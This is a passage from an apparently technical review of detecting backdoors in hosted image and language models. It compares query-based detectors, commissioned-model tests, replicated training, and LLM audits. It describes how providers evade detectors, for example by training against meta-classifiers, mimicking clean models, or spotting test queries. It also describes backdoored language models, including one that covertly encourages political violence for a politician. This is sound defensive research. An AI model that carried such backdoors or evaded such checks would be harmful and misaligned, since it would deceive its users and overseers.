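These scores are very high for a method with query access, but they come from tests on few models. Huang and colleagues used 30 clean and 30 backdoored models for small photographs and traffic signs. A detector that flags none of 30 clean models could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if 1% of services had backdoors, fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

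The paper is also inconsistent in places. The averages in its text, 0.899 for Tiny-ImageNet and 0.9996 for ImageNet, do not match its results for the individual attacks. It reports a perfect score for blended triggers on small photographs with 0.3% of the training data poisoned, but only 0.61 in another experiment with 5% poisoned.

The choice of second task can greatly affect the results. The main experiments used the STL-10 collection, which shares nine of its ten kinds of object with the small photographs and so was hardly a new task for those models. When Huang and colleagues used house numbers instead, the average score stayed at 0.995 for small photographs but fell to 0.90 for traffic signs, where the scores included 0.87 for patches and 0.50 for warping. If that test again used 30 models of each kind, the scores for patches are consistent with a detector that caught every backdoored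 model and wrongly flagged eight clean ones, and the scores for warping are consistent with a detector that flagged every model.

BProm also works poorly when a trigger shifts every class to a different one, a case MNTD handled well. Huang and colleagues present BProm as more accurate than MNTD on small photographs, but the MNTD figures they quote match those in the original MNTD paper, where the tested models were about 61% accurate. The models used to test BProm were about 93% accurate, so the results are not directly comparable.

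### When the architecture is unknown

A client usually doesn't know the hosted model's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged. Xu and colleagues used six architectures for telling dogs from cats to test whether this matters. They trained MNTD on five of them and tested it on the sixth, and the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.90.

MNTD did much worse in a later re-test. In *ArcGen*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained it on three architectures and found that it did little better than chance on some other architectures. Clean models with different architectures give different scores for the same input, and these differences can hide the signs of a backdoor.

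ArcGen, Yang and colleagues' own method, adds layers that process the scores before they reach the meta-classifier. They trained another network to predict the architecture from the processed scores, and trained the added layers to make those predictions fail. They also gave reference models with different architectures the same trigger and target class, and trained the layers to produce similar results for them. The table shows the AUROC for traffic-sign models with patch triggers.

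| Architecture of the tested model | Among the reference models? | MNTD | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.62 |

ArcGen is a clear improvement, but a tester facing an unknown model can't tell whether ArcGen will score 0.94 or 0.62 on it. The result depends heavily on which reference architectures the tester includes. When Yang and colleagues replaced the simplest of their three with MobileNetV2, ArcGen's score for EfficientNetB0 rose from 0.62 to 0.90. Adding more architectures did not always help, and they could not explain why.

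ArcGen also did fairly well on an unfamiliar attack. For digit models whose trigger was a pattern of faint stripes, it scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on architectures missing from the reference set, compared with 0.69 to 0.82 for MNTD. It was less reliable when the tester's data didn't match the hosted model's training data. When the reference models were trained on ten kinds of ImageNet object and the hosted models on ten others, its overall AUROC was 0.76 for patches and 0.74 for blended triggers.

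BProm may depend less on architecture. Huang and colleagues used one architecture for the reference models and another for the tested ones, and got an AUROC of 1.00 for three attacks. But they tested only one such pairing, and Yang and colleagues did not include BProm in their comparison. The simplest remedy is to ask the provider for the architecture, which reveals far less than the weights do. If the provider disclosed its whole training recipe, the tester could build matching reference models, as Berta and colleagues propose.

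### A provider that knows the method

The basic version of MNTD does not protect against a provider that has a copy of the meta-classifier and its ten inputs. The provider can add the meta-classifier's score to the training loss, so that the model learns the backdoor while also learning to give answers that look clean. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, this always evaded detection and barely reduced the model's accuracy or the attack's success rate.

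To counter a provider that trains its model to evade the meta-classifier, the tester can give the meta-classifier random weights, keep them secret and tune only the inputs. The tester can do this afresh for every examination without retraining the reference models, which take a lot of compute to train. A provider can still train against its own random meta-classifier, but it can't know whether the tester's is similar. Across nine combinations of task and attack, the AUROC against such a provider averaged 0.89, with a low of 0.76.

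A provider can also evade MNTD without copying any part of it. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition whose organisers made backdoored models by starting from clean ones and penalising any drift from normal behaviour. MNTD's AUROC was 0.63 on these models, and 0.50 in the final round on digit models that a competing team had designed to be even harder to detect.

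In another part of the competition, MNTD did no better than chance on the winning teams' models, even when the organisers trained it on the models that teams had built to evade it. The best detectors in the competition scored nearly 1.00, but they used the models' weights.

There is less evidence on the newer methods. Huang and colleagues tried attacks with very little poisoned data and attacks that leave the training labels unchanged, but neither kind targets the signal BProm uses, and they say they don't know how an attacker would do that. Yang and colleagues tested ArcGen against an attacker with full knowledge who retrained backdoored models to evade it. ArcGen's AUROC fell below 0.6 for some architectures but stayed above MNTD's.

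A dishonest provider could also evade all three methods by recognising the test queries and answering them with a clean model. MNTD's inputs start as noise and BProm's are small pictures in coloured frames, so neither looks like a photograph of a road sign. None of these experiments covers this weakness.

### What the tester pays

These methods shift much of the cost from queries to training. All three need soft labels.

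| | MNTD | BProm | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 4,096 (256 also gave good results) | 20 | 1,536 |
| Data | 2% of a training set | 1% to 10% of a test set | 45% of a training set |
| Training time | 14 hours on one graphics card, for digits | 4.8 hours on one card | 48 hours on eight cards, plus 3.5 hours for the meta-classifier |
| Queries to the hosted model | 10 | No total reported | One fixed set |

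At $1 per thousand queries, MNTD's ten queries would cost one cent, while a DeBackdoor search of a 43-class service would cost about $13,800. But MNTD's training time is for tiny digit models that take 12 seconds each to train. At ArcGen's 15 minutes per model, training 4,096 models would occupy one graphics card for about 43 days. The amount of data ArcGen needs is a more serious obstacle for the traffic-sign company, because a client with nearly half of a full training set might not need to rent a model.

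BProm takes little compute to train, but it has to search for a new frame on every hosted model. If the search tried 10,000 frames with 100 pictures each, it would need a million queries. That would cost $1,000 and take 28 hours at ten queries a second, still well below the estimates for B3D and AEVA.

A tester can reuse a meta-classifier from MNTD or ArcGen on many services, but only if the services perform the same task. Yang and colleagues point out that the meta-classifier works for a fixed number of classes, so a service that recognizes 50 kinds of sign would need a different one from a service that recognizes 43. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a method that needs neither reference models nor data. But it feeds random noise directly into the model's final layers, so the tester must have the model file.

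### Why the model comes before its inputs

The methods so far all judge the model. A client could instead screen each input as it arrives. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues propose TeCo, an input-level detector that needs only hard labels. It damages the input in 15 ways, such as adding noise, at five levels of severity. For each type of damage, it records the level at which the service's answer first changes, or 6 if the answer never changes.

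An ordinary image tends to fail at similar levels across different kinds of damage. A triggered image may withstand some kinds completely and fail immediately under others, depending on whether the trigger survives. TeCo therefore flags inputs whose levels have a large standard deviation. With four kinds of damage, levels of 3, 3, 4 and 3 have a standard deviation of 0.4, while the standard deviation of 1, 6, 6 and 2 is 2.3.

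*SCALE-UP* (2023) describes another detector that needs only hard labels. It multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the model's predicted label stays the same, which tends to happen when the image contains a trigger.

Huang and colleagues found that the filters TeCo and SCALE-UP work badly on clean models, and not only when the trigger is a patch. With blended triggers, TeCo's AUROC was 0.73 on a backdoored model and 0.40 on a clean one, and SCALE-UP's was 0.77 and 0.46. With warping, TeCo's was 0.93 and 0.44, and SCALE-UP's was 0.78 and 0.42. A clean model has no special reaction to a trigger, so the filters have nothing to detect. At an AUROC of 0.5, a filter strict enough to reject half of the triggered images would typically also reject about half of the ordinary ones.

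Even on a backdoored model, most rejections will be mistakes if triggers are rare. A filter that wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary inputs will reject about 50,000 in a million, perhaps to stop a single triggered one. TeCo also needs up to 76 queries for each input, one for the original and 75 for the damaged copies. That is too slow for a car approaching a junction, and it could multiply the client's bill by 76.

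Xu and colleagues add that the client has to test the model only once, whereas a filter must run on every input. The client can therefore use the filter only for services that fail the test or that it distrusts for other reasons.

### Using a suspect service anyway

A client may have to use a service that failed the test. The client can then clean every input before sending it, rather than reject suspicious inputs and get no answer for them. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this without querying the service. The client needs only a small set of clean images resembling those it will send.

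BDFirewall removes triggers in three stages, from most to least visible. For a patch, one network finds the area that doesn't belong and another fills it in, so a yellow square on a stop sign should become red paint again. For a faint pattern blended over the whole image, a network removes the real picture as if it were noise, and BDFirewall subtracts the resulting estimate of the pattern from the input. For nearly invisible triggers, BDFirewall adds a little noise to break them up, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to clean up noisy pictures.

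Li and colleagues tested BDFirewall on 11 attacks. They report that, compared with earlier defences, it lowered the attack success rate by an average of 33.25% and raised accuracy on triggered images by an average of 29.64%. It was also up to 111 times faster, largely because its diffusion model cleans the image in one step instead of a hundred or more. The speed matters for the traffic-sign company, whose software has to react while the car is moving.

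Cleaning can remove only what someone has added to an image, so if a particular bridge in the background triggers the backdoor, the bridge will still be there afterwards. Cleaning may also damage harmless images. Before relying on it, the client can measure the damage by running its own labelled photographs through the cleaner and checking how much the service's accuracy falls.

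## Experiments that commission a model from the provider

A trigger such as a bridge in the background is as hard to find by searching as it is to remove, because Neural Cleanse and similar methods look for unusually small changes, and a bridge need not be small. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that labels green cars as frogs. The attacker only has to relabel the few green cars in the training set. In one network built for the paper, handwritten eights on a blue background were classified as threes 98.3% of the time, while accuracy on clean images was 98.2%. The paper's detector, SODA, measures how much each hidden unit contributes to each class and looks for odd patterns. It needs the weights, so a client with only query access can't run it.

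Berta and colleagues avoid searching for a trigger by having the tester order a new model from the provider. The tester supplies the training data, so it can train versions of the same model without a backdoor and check whether the delivered one resembles them.

### Placing the order

In this scenario, a consumer protection authority tests a provider that trains models on its customers' data. The authority acts as a mystery shopper, posing as an ordinary customer. It gives the provider a dataset and a training recipe that fixes the model's architecture and training settings. Once the provider delivers the trained model, the authority has to decide whether the provider secretly added training pictures that give one class a hidden second meaning, so that "horse", for example, also covers fruit.

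Training isn't perfectly repeatable in practice, because parallel processors add numbers in varying orders and the rounding errors differ each time. Berta and colleagues therefore assume that the provider can't guarantee an exact repeat, or could do so only at high cost. This means the authority can't simply run the recipe itself and compare the two sets of weights number by number, and a dishonest provider can pass off tampering as normal variation. The authority has to find out how much honestly trained models differ from one another and whether the delivered model differs by more.

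### Measuring the distance from honest models

Berta and colleagues mainly used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and Imagenette, a set of larger ones, each with ten classes. In most of the experiments, the authority's reference pool has 14 clean and 14 backdoored models. The clean ones differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. For each backdoored one, they picked a class at random and added pictures of something outside the task. The authority does not know which extra pictures a dishonest provider would use.

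To compare two models, the authority sends both the same images. For each image it takes the two lists of raw scores, z₁ and z₂, before the models convert them into shares that add up to 1, and calculates the cosine distance:

distance on one image = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) ÷ (|z₁| |z₂|)

The distance is 0.06 between the lists (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0), which have their highest values for the same class, and 0.53 between (4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0), which have them for different classes. The distance d between the two models is the standard deviation of these values over all the images. Berta and colleagues tried other formulas, including one that uses only the predicted labels, and found this combination the most reliable overall.

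The score of a model θ is its typical distance from the clean reference models θᵢ:

s(θ) = median of d(θ, θᵢ)

The median prevents one odd reference model from distorting the result. The authority then chooses the threshold that gives the highest Youden's J on its own pool, taking the middle of the range if several tie. Suppose the clean models score between 0.19 and 0.24 and the backdoored ones between 0.30 and 0.45. Any threshold between 0.24 and 0.30 separates them perfectly, so the authority uses 0.27. If the delivered model's distances from five clean models are 0.20, 0.22, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.41, its score is the median, 0.23, and it passes because that is below the threshold.

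The access the authority needs depends on the images it uses. With ordinary test images, training images or random noise, it needs only the raw scores. A typical soft-label service returns shares, which do not fully determine the raw scores, because adding the same number to every raw score changes the cosine distance but not the shares. To make adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the model, the authority needs gradients and therefore the weights.

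The procedure also uses the activity of the model's last hidden layer and "inverted" images, which the authority generates to activate a class strongly while differing from clean examples of it. When Berta and colleagues inverted a model whose "horse" class had a fruit-and-vegetable backdoor, the images for "horse" looked like fruit.

### How well the comparison worked

The authority can also order adversarial training, in which the provider trains on images altered to be as misleading as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The experiments used two robustness levels, ε = 4/255 and ε = 8/255, where 255 is the full range of a pixel value. The table gives Youden's J for each pool of 28 models. For the distance methods, each model is tested with a threshold set on the other 27. A dash means no result.

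| | Access | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, 4/255 | Imagenette, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, test images | Raw scores | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Distance, training images | Raw scores | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Distance, random noise | Raw scores | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
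| Distance, adversarial images | Weights | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Distance, inverted images | Weights | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| K-Arm | Weights | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DFTND | Weights | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | – |
| SCALE-UP, best of three image sets | Hard labels | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| SODA | Weights | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | – | – | – |

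Ordinary test images worked as well as any method that needed the weights. There are 14 models of each kind, so each mistake lowers J by 1/14, or about 0.07, and a J of 0.86 means the method misjudged two of the 28 models. J is the same whether those mistakes are two false alarms or two missed backdoors, but the difference matters to a client. If 1% of providers' models had backdoors and both mistakes were false alarms, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. If both were misses, there would be no false alarms in the sample, but the method would miss one backdoor in seven.

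The samples are small. Berta and colleagues calculate that after 26 correct verdicts out of 28, the true J could be as low as 0.58 at the 95% confidence level. Even 28 correct verdicts are compatible with a J of 0.80. They also chose the distance formula by its performance on four of the six pools in the table, which probably inflates the results a little.

Further experiments with standard training are a tougher check. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary test images, J was 1.00 for a wide residual network and a vision transformer, and 0.86 for a third architecture, ConvNeXt. Changing the data lowered J more, to 0.43 for telling dog breeds apart and 0.50 for recognising 100 people's faces, which means 20 and 21 correct verdicts out of 28. Adversarial images raised J to 0.79 for dogs, and training images raised it to 0.71 for faces. Before it places an order, an authority can find the best kind of image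 on its own pool and pick a task on which the method works, but a client who needs a face recogniser has less choice of task.

The rival detectors did much worse, partly because they were designed to detect other things. K-Arm searches for small triggers. DFTND looks for classes that a single perturbation can reach from many images, and it labeled every CIFAR-10 model clean. SCALE-UP classifies inputs rather than models, so Berta and colleagues had to combine its scores over many images to classify a model. Sun and colleagues designed SODA for triggers that belong to another class of the same task, such as green cars, which belong to the car class, whereas the extra pictures here came from outside the task. The comparison leaves out DeBackdoor, which needs only soft labels and detected every semantic backdoor in one of Popovic and colleagues' tests.

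A provider can't evade detection by putting a backdoor into every class, though this tactic defeats methods that look for one odd class. J was 1.00 against such models with every kind of image except random noise. The authority also doesn't need the vast pool of reference models that some meta-classifiers require, since adding more beyond the first few brought little improvement.

A provider that knows the method can train its backdoored model to imitate a clean one. Close imitation tends to weaken the backdoor, but it also makes detection harder. Berta and colleagues tested this with 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, of which 15 were imitators. With 180 reference models, some of them also imitators, the test reached a J of 0.72 using inverted images (43 of 50 verdicts correct) and 0.48 using ordinary test images (37 of 50). Weight access therefore made a large difference against a careful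 provider but little against a careless one. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that a better imitation might evade the test more often.

The estimated total cost is about a hundred times that of training one model. The authority pays it once and can reuse the threshold on any number of providers, as long as the task stays secret. The method makes little sense for a single client, because a company that built such a pool for its own task would already have 14 clean models, trained on computers it trusts, and could use one of those instead of the provider's.

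### Sending the same job to several providers

Many clients lack the computing power to train reference models. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD), in which the client gets them from other providers instead. One main provider does all the training in short sub-runs and returns the weights after each. For some sub-runs, the client also sends the same starting weights, data and settings to other providers.

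Honest providers should return similar models because they all trained them on the same task. A dishonest provider also trains a backdoor into its model, so that model should differ from those of honest providers and from those of dishonest providers that used a different backdoor.

The client compares the models using a measure called Zest. The client hides random parts of some reference images, records how each model labels them, and fits simple linear formulas that predict the labels from the parts left visible. The coefficients of these formulas form each model's signature, and the distance between two models is the cosine distance between their signatures. Zest needs only query access, but the client must exchange weights with the providers to carry out the sub-runs.

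Suppose 16 providers complete a sub-run and the client believes that at least eight are honest. There are 120 pairs of models, of which at least 28 are pairs of honest ones. The client sorts the 120 distances and finds the 28 neighbouring values with the smallest variance, which should belong to the honest pairs. An honest provider should then have seven distances that resemble those 28, one for each of the other honest providers. The client checks this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

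D = largest value of |F(x) − G(x)| over all x

Here F(x) is the share of the 28 distances that are no larger than x, and G(x) is the corresponding share of the provider's seven. D is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. The client rejects the provider if an honest one would produce a D at least this large less than 1% of the time.

Jia and colleagues ran this test 15 times, each time with eight honest and eight malicious providers, which they simulated on separate machines. RTTD caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones, an accuracy of 99.6%. The malicious providers used patches, warping, reduced colour depth and nearly invisible learned patterns, but no semantic backdoors. In these tests, each model was half-trained when the sub-run began. When the sub-run came at the very beginning of training instead, honest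 models drifted further apart and accuracy fell to 74.0%. Jia and colleagues consider this a minor weakness because later clean training tends to erase a backdoor planted so early.

The client needs about six honest providers to keep accuracy above 95%, whether there are eight or 22 providers in total. Another outlier rule worked with as few as five providers in total, but Jia and colleagues chose its cut-off to suit their own results and do not claim it would work elsewhere.

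Collusion makes backdoors harder to detect. In one experiment, three providers each did the same job five times, and one of them returned the same backdoored model every time. RTTD still caught the dishonest provider, because the other ten models came from honest ones. If models from colluding providers equal or outnumber those from honest providers, many verdicts could be wrong. Without collusion, six honest providers out of 15 are enough.

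How much of the training the client replicates determines the chance of catching a provider that tampers with a single step. If the client replicates m of the sub-runs, each k steps long, in a training run of T steps, then

chance of checking the tampered step = mk ÷ T

extra training steps = mk(n − 1)

where n is the number of providers. One of the CIFAR-10 jobs had 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps. Replicating nine of them with 12 providers would give a 20% chance of checking the right step and cost as much as 2.2 additional training runs. Replicating everything would cost 11 additional runs. A real attacker would probably have to tamper with many steps to stop the backdoor from fading, which improves the client's chances.

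In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a malicious provider could not make its model look honest, even when it knew the Zest measure and the reference images. Jia and colleagues also correctly judged all five providers in a trial with a language model that sorts news articles, but they knew of no suitable distance for models that generate text. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the comparison to a language model, but a provider that shaped its manipulation to pass still succeeded on most of its targets.

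RTTD checks what the providers did during the sub-run, so honest providers correctly passed even when the starting weights already contained a backdoor. The client would learn that nobody had tampered with the training but would still have a backdoored model.

### When the model is already on sale

The traffic-sign company rents a finished model, which the provider may have trained on its own photographs using a private procedure. Neither method can test that model. Berta and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for services built on the provider's private data, because the authority can't train its reference models without those data. RTTD requires several providers to do the same job from the same starting weights.

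A commissioned model that passes the test is therefore evidence about the provider, and the value of that evidence depends on how likely a dishonest provider is to poison a stranger's order. Suppose that 1% of providers are dishonest and that the test misjudges one in 14 clean models and one in 14 poisoned ones. If dishonest providers poison every order, a pass lowers the probability that this provider is dishonest from 1% to 0.08%. If they poison one order in ten, the probability falls only to 0.91%. An attacker targeting one particular bank has no reason to poison other customers' orders. An honest provider could also pass every test and still offer a backdoored model if it had unknowingly built that model on a supplier's backdoored one.

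A dishonest provider may also recognise a test order and, as Berta and colleagues accept, leave the backdoor out. They recommend keeping the task secret and ordering through subcontractors, who must know what they are taking part in. They also advise the authority to announce publicly that it carries out such tests. This is a good approach for commissioned models, since a provider that can't tell test orders from real ones risks exposure every time it poisons a model. But test orders may be hard to disguise. The most reliable version of the test asks for adversarial training, which could be an unusual request, and every reuse of the same dataset gives providers another chance to notice. The threat of exposure also doesn't protect clients who rent finished models, because a provider always knows which of its models are finished products and which are orders.

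Jia and colleagues suggest a similar trial, perhaps with synthetic training data, before a client buys a provider's computing services. They point out that this assumes a provider that was honest in the trial will not turn malicious later.

A failed order is easier to act on, but it only shows that the provider departed from the recipe, which does not prove that a backdoor exists. A provider that trained for fewer rounds than agreed to save money could also fail. Berta and colleagues reply that such practices harm customers too, so detecting them is not necessarily a flaw.

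European Union consumer protection rules, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex (2025), already let authorities make test purchases of goods and services under a false identity and examine what they buy. The market surveillance rules, also on EUR-Lex (2024), let them acquire product samples in the same way and reverse-engineer them. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, a page on the EU's AI Act, the market surveillance powers extend to AI systems covered by the Act, and authorities may acquire and inspect samples remotely. An authority can therefore examine a finished model as well as commission a new one.

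For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the authority can also demand the training data where its work requires it. The authority could then train reference models on the provider's data and measure the finished model's distance from them, which could remove the obstacle of private data. If the provider removed its poisoned images before handing over the data, the reference models would be clean and the finished model should stand out. If it left them in, the reference models would learn the backdoor too, and the authority would have to find the poisoned images by inspecting the data. Berta and colleagues did not test this use of their method.

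## Experiments on hosted language models

Most tests for image classifiers depend on a short list of possible answers. Neural Cleanse and B3D search for a trigger for each class in turn, and Berta and colleagues' test compares two models' scores for the same classes. A hosted language model returns text, so there is no such list. An attacker might want the model to produce a fixed sentence, insert a flaw into computer code or criticise a particular person, and the tester doesn't know which.

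Searching for the trigger is no easier. One small open model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so a four-token trigger is one of about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possibilities. Tokens are discrete, so the tester can't adjust a guess in small steps, as they could with an image patch.

A backdoor's trigger can be something other than a single phrase. In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built backdoors, including one that makes the model turn hostile whenever the conversation is about a certain famous person. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and cites earlier work in which the trigger is several short strings spread over a conversation.

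The tester also has to recognise bad output. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" is plainly wrong, but a person or another language model has to judge whether an answer is unfairly hostile. Hughes and colleagues needed different judges for different attacks, and they assume the tester knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

Many text backdoors also respond to inputs other than the planted trigger, which gives a tester more chances to set one off by accident. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers, and that the position of the trigger in the prompt hardly mattered. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to drop its safety rules when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden, and mentions of Donald Trump or Barack Obama worked up to 97% of the time. An attacker can prevent these accidental activations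 by training the model on near misses.

### Feeding the model its own output

Some query methods look for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next one unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT, a method from 2025, tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and follows the most likely continuations across a range of harmless prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 language models. But BAIT needs the probability of each token, the equivalent of soft labels, and has no fixed sentence to follow if the attacker's output varies.

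Another method, ICLScan, needs only 10 to 20 queries. The tester puts examples of a new trigger into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, because a model that already has a backdoor picks up a second one more easily. ICLScan's scores were close to perfect, but the tester has to know in advance what kind of misbehaviour the attacker wants.

Hasan and Hossain's own method, self-feeding, needs only the text of the answers and a way to recognise malicious ones. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a coffee recipe, and then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt:

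xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ)

Each step is a separate query, so the model has no record of the earlier ones. The tester stops when an answer looks malicious, or after ten steps.

The experiment used six open models with between 3 and 15 billion weights. Hasan and Hossain trained each on 1,600 backdoor examples and 400 ordinary ones. Each backdoor example paired a request such as "show my login credentials" with the name of one of 11 kinds of attack. The name stood in for real malicious output. Hasan and Hossain then ran 20 chains on each trained model, starting each chain from a different everyday prompt, and 20 more on its clean original. As a comparison, they sent each prompt ten times without feeding the output back.

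| Model | Weights | Chains that set off the backdoor (of 20) | Repeated prompts that did so (of 20) | False alarms on the clean model (of 20 chains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Self-feeding raised 25 alarms, of which 23 were correct, for a pooled precision of 92.0%. But that figure counts individual chains, half of which ran on backdoored models. A client needs a verdict on the whole model, and at that level self-feeding flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. At those rates, if 1% of services had backdoors, only about 5% of flagged services would have one.

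Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2 and occurred because the test looked for keywords. One answer listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition, and another described a surveillance system in a science-fiction story. A person reading the answers would have dismissed both. The false alarms appeared at the sixth and seventh steps, so four-step chains would have avoided them, kept all five detections and used 60% fewer queries. But the four-step limit was chosen using the same results it is judged on, and even if none of the six clean models had caused a false alarm, that would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

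Gemma-3 never produced malicious output under either method. Hasan and Hossain suggest that it may have learned the backdoor poorly or its earlier safety training may have suppressed the output. They did not try the actual trigger phrases on it, so it is unclear whether it had a working backdoor.

A single chain succeeded only 19.2% of the time, but a tester can run many. If each chain has a 5% chance of setting off the backdoor, 20 independent chains have a 64% chance of doing so at least once. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 2%. The experiment is a poor guide to the chance for a realistic backdoor, because 80% of its training examples were poisoned. Feeding a model's answer back as if a user had written it makes the model more likely to write what a user would write next, and in this training data a user's message was usually a trigger. One Mistral chain began with "What is Python?",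 and its answers shortened to repeated offers of help. The model wrote a request for database credentials at the eighth step, and that request set off the backdoor at the ninth. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning at 1% to 3% of the training data and acknowledge that self-feeding could work much less well at those levels.

There is some evidence that models rarely reveal a backdoor unprompted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Self-feeding is worth trying first because it takes at most 200 queries, which cost 20 cents at $1 per thousand, but a pass is weak evidence that the model is safe.

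### Checking the reason as well as the label

Many companies use language models as classifiers, for example to moderate comments or sort customer messages. These models can give a reason for each label, and a backdoor that changes the label may leave the reason unconvincing. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) tests this idea with a score, Groundedness Drift. It is an input-level detector, which screens single inputs while the service is in use.

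The client asks for a label and a one-sentence summary, then measures how much of the summary rests on the input:

D(x) = 1 − max(G₁, G₂)

G₁ is the share of the summary's meaningful words that also appear in the input. G₂ is the similarity between the summary and its best-matching clause in the input, with more weight on distinctive words. The client calculates both without another query. A higher D means the summary is less related to the input.

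One film review in the experiment calls the film "god awful". When the attacker inserts the meaningless trigger "cf", the model labels the review positive. A summary of the altered review such as "charming and heartfelt" would share no meaningful words with it, so D would be 1. For the original review, a summary such as "god awful, hard to watch" would share at least two of its four meaningful words with the text, so D would be at most 0.5.

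To set a threshold for each label, the client runs 256 clean examples through the service and groups them by the label the service assigns. Each threshold is the score that only 5% of the examples in that group exceed. With four news topics as labels, each group has about 64 examples, so its threshold depends on roughly the three highest scores.

Liu and Zou tested the method on two models with 7 billion weights, five classification tasks and four kinds of attack. Before screening, the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time. In 37 of the 40 combinations, the AUROC was at least 0.98 and, with a false-alarm budget of 5%, no more than 1.9% of triggered inputs both passed screening and received the attacker's label. The actual false-alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%. The other three combinations all involved one of the models sorting news articles. In the worst case, where the trigger was a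 natural-sounding sentence, the AUROC was 0.75 and half the attacks still succeeded.

Groundedness Drift did better than every method in the comparison, including one that looks for out-of-place words and several that check whether the model's reasoning agrees with its answer. It adds no queries if the client already asks for reasons, but it can't be used on a service that returns only labels.

The attackers in these tests had poisoned only the labels. When Liu and Zou also trained the news classifier to give a plausible, well-grounded reason for the wrong label, the AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, and 69% to 92% of attacks succeeded even at an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%.

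A second check, designed for this case, asks the model to quote its evidence, then has it classify the quotes alone, the article without the quotes, and separate parts of the article. Disagreement between these answers is suspicious, since a trigger in one sentence shouldn't affect how the model classifies the rest. The check takes up to 12 queries per input. It raised the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67, but 46% to 63% of attacks still got through at the same budget. It relies on the suspect model to assess its own evidence, and a quote can contain the trigger. A client who suspects the provider should not rely on either score, because the provider can train the model's reasons as easily as its labels.

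### A hidden loyalty to one politician

A model with a covert loyalty is even harder to test, because neither its trigger nor its misbehaviour is fixed text. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that researchers should prioritise such models. Lamerton and Roger built some to test whether an auditor with query access could find the loyalty.

The experiments used three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each was trained to encourage extreme and harmful acts, such as political violence, if the user had extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. Otherwise it was to behave like an ordinary assistant. The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, both conditions held and the model encouraged the user. In others, the user was merely frustrated or supported a different politician,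 and the model refused to help with anything extreme. An additional penalty kept each model's answers to everyday questions close to those of the original model.

The loyalty appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of new conversations that met both conditions, in order of model size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about another politician. The examples of refusal kept these last two rates low, since a 7-billion-weight model trained without them showed the loyalty in 22% of conversations without the extreme views and 19% of those about another politician. An attacker who prepares this extra training data can therefore remove much of the behavior outside the two conditions that would help a tester find the backdoor.

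The auditors used five techniques adapted from an earlier blind auditing exercise:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of a revealing answer for the model to complete
- doing the same with a private "scratchpad" in which the model appears to plan its answer
- removing the chat format and having the model continue a sentence about its secret loyalty
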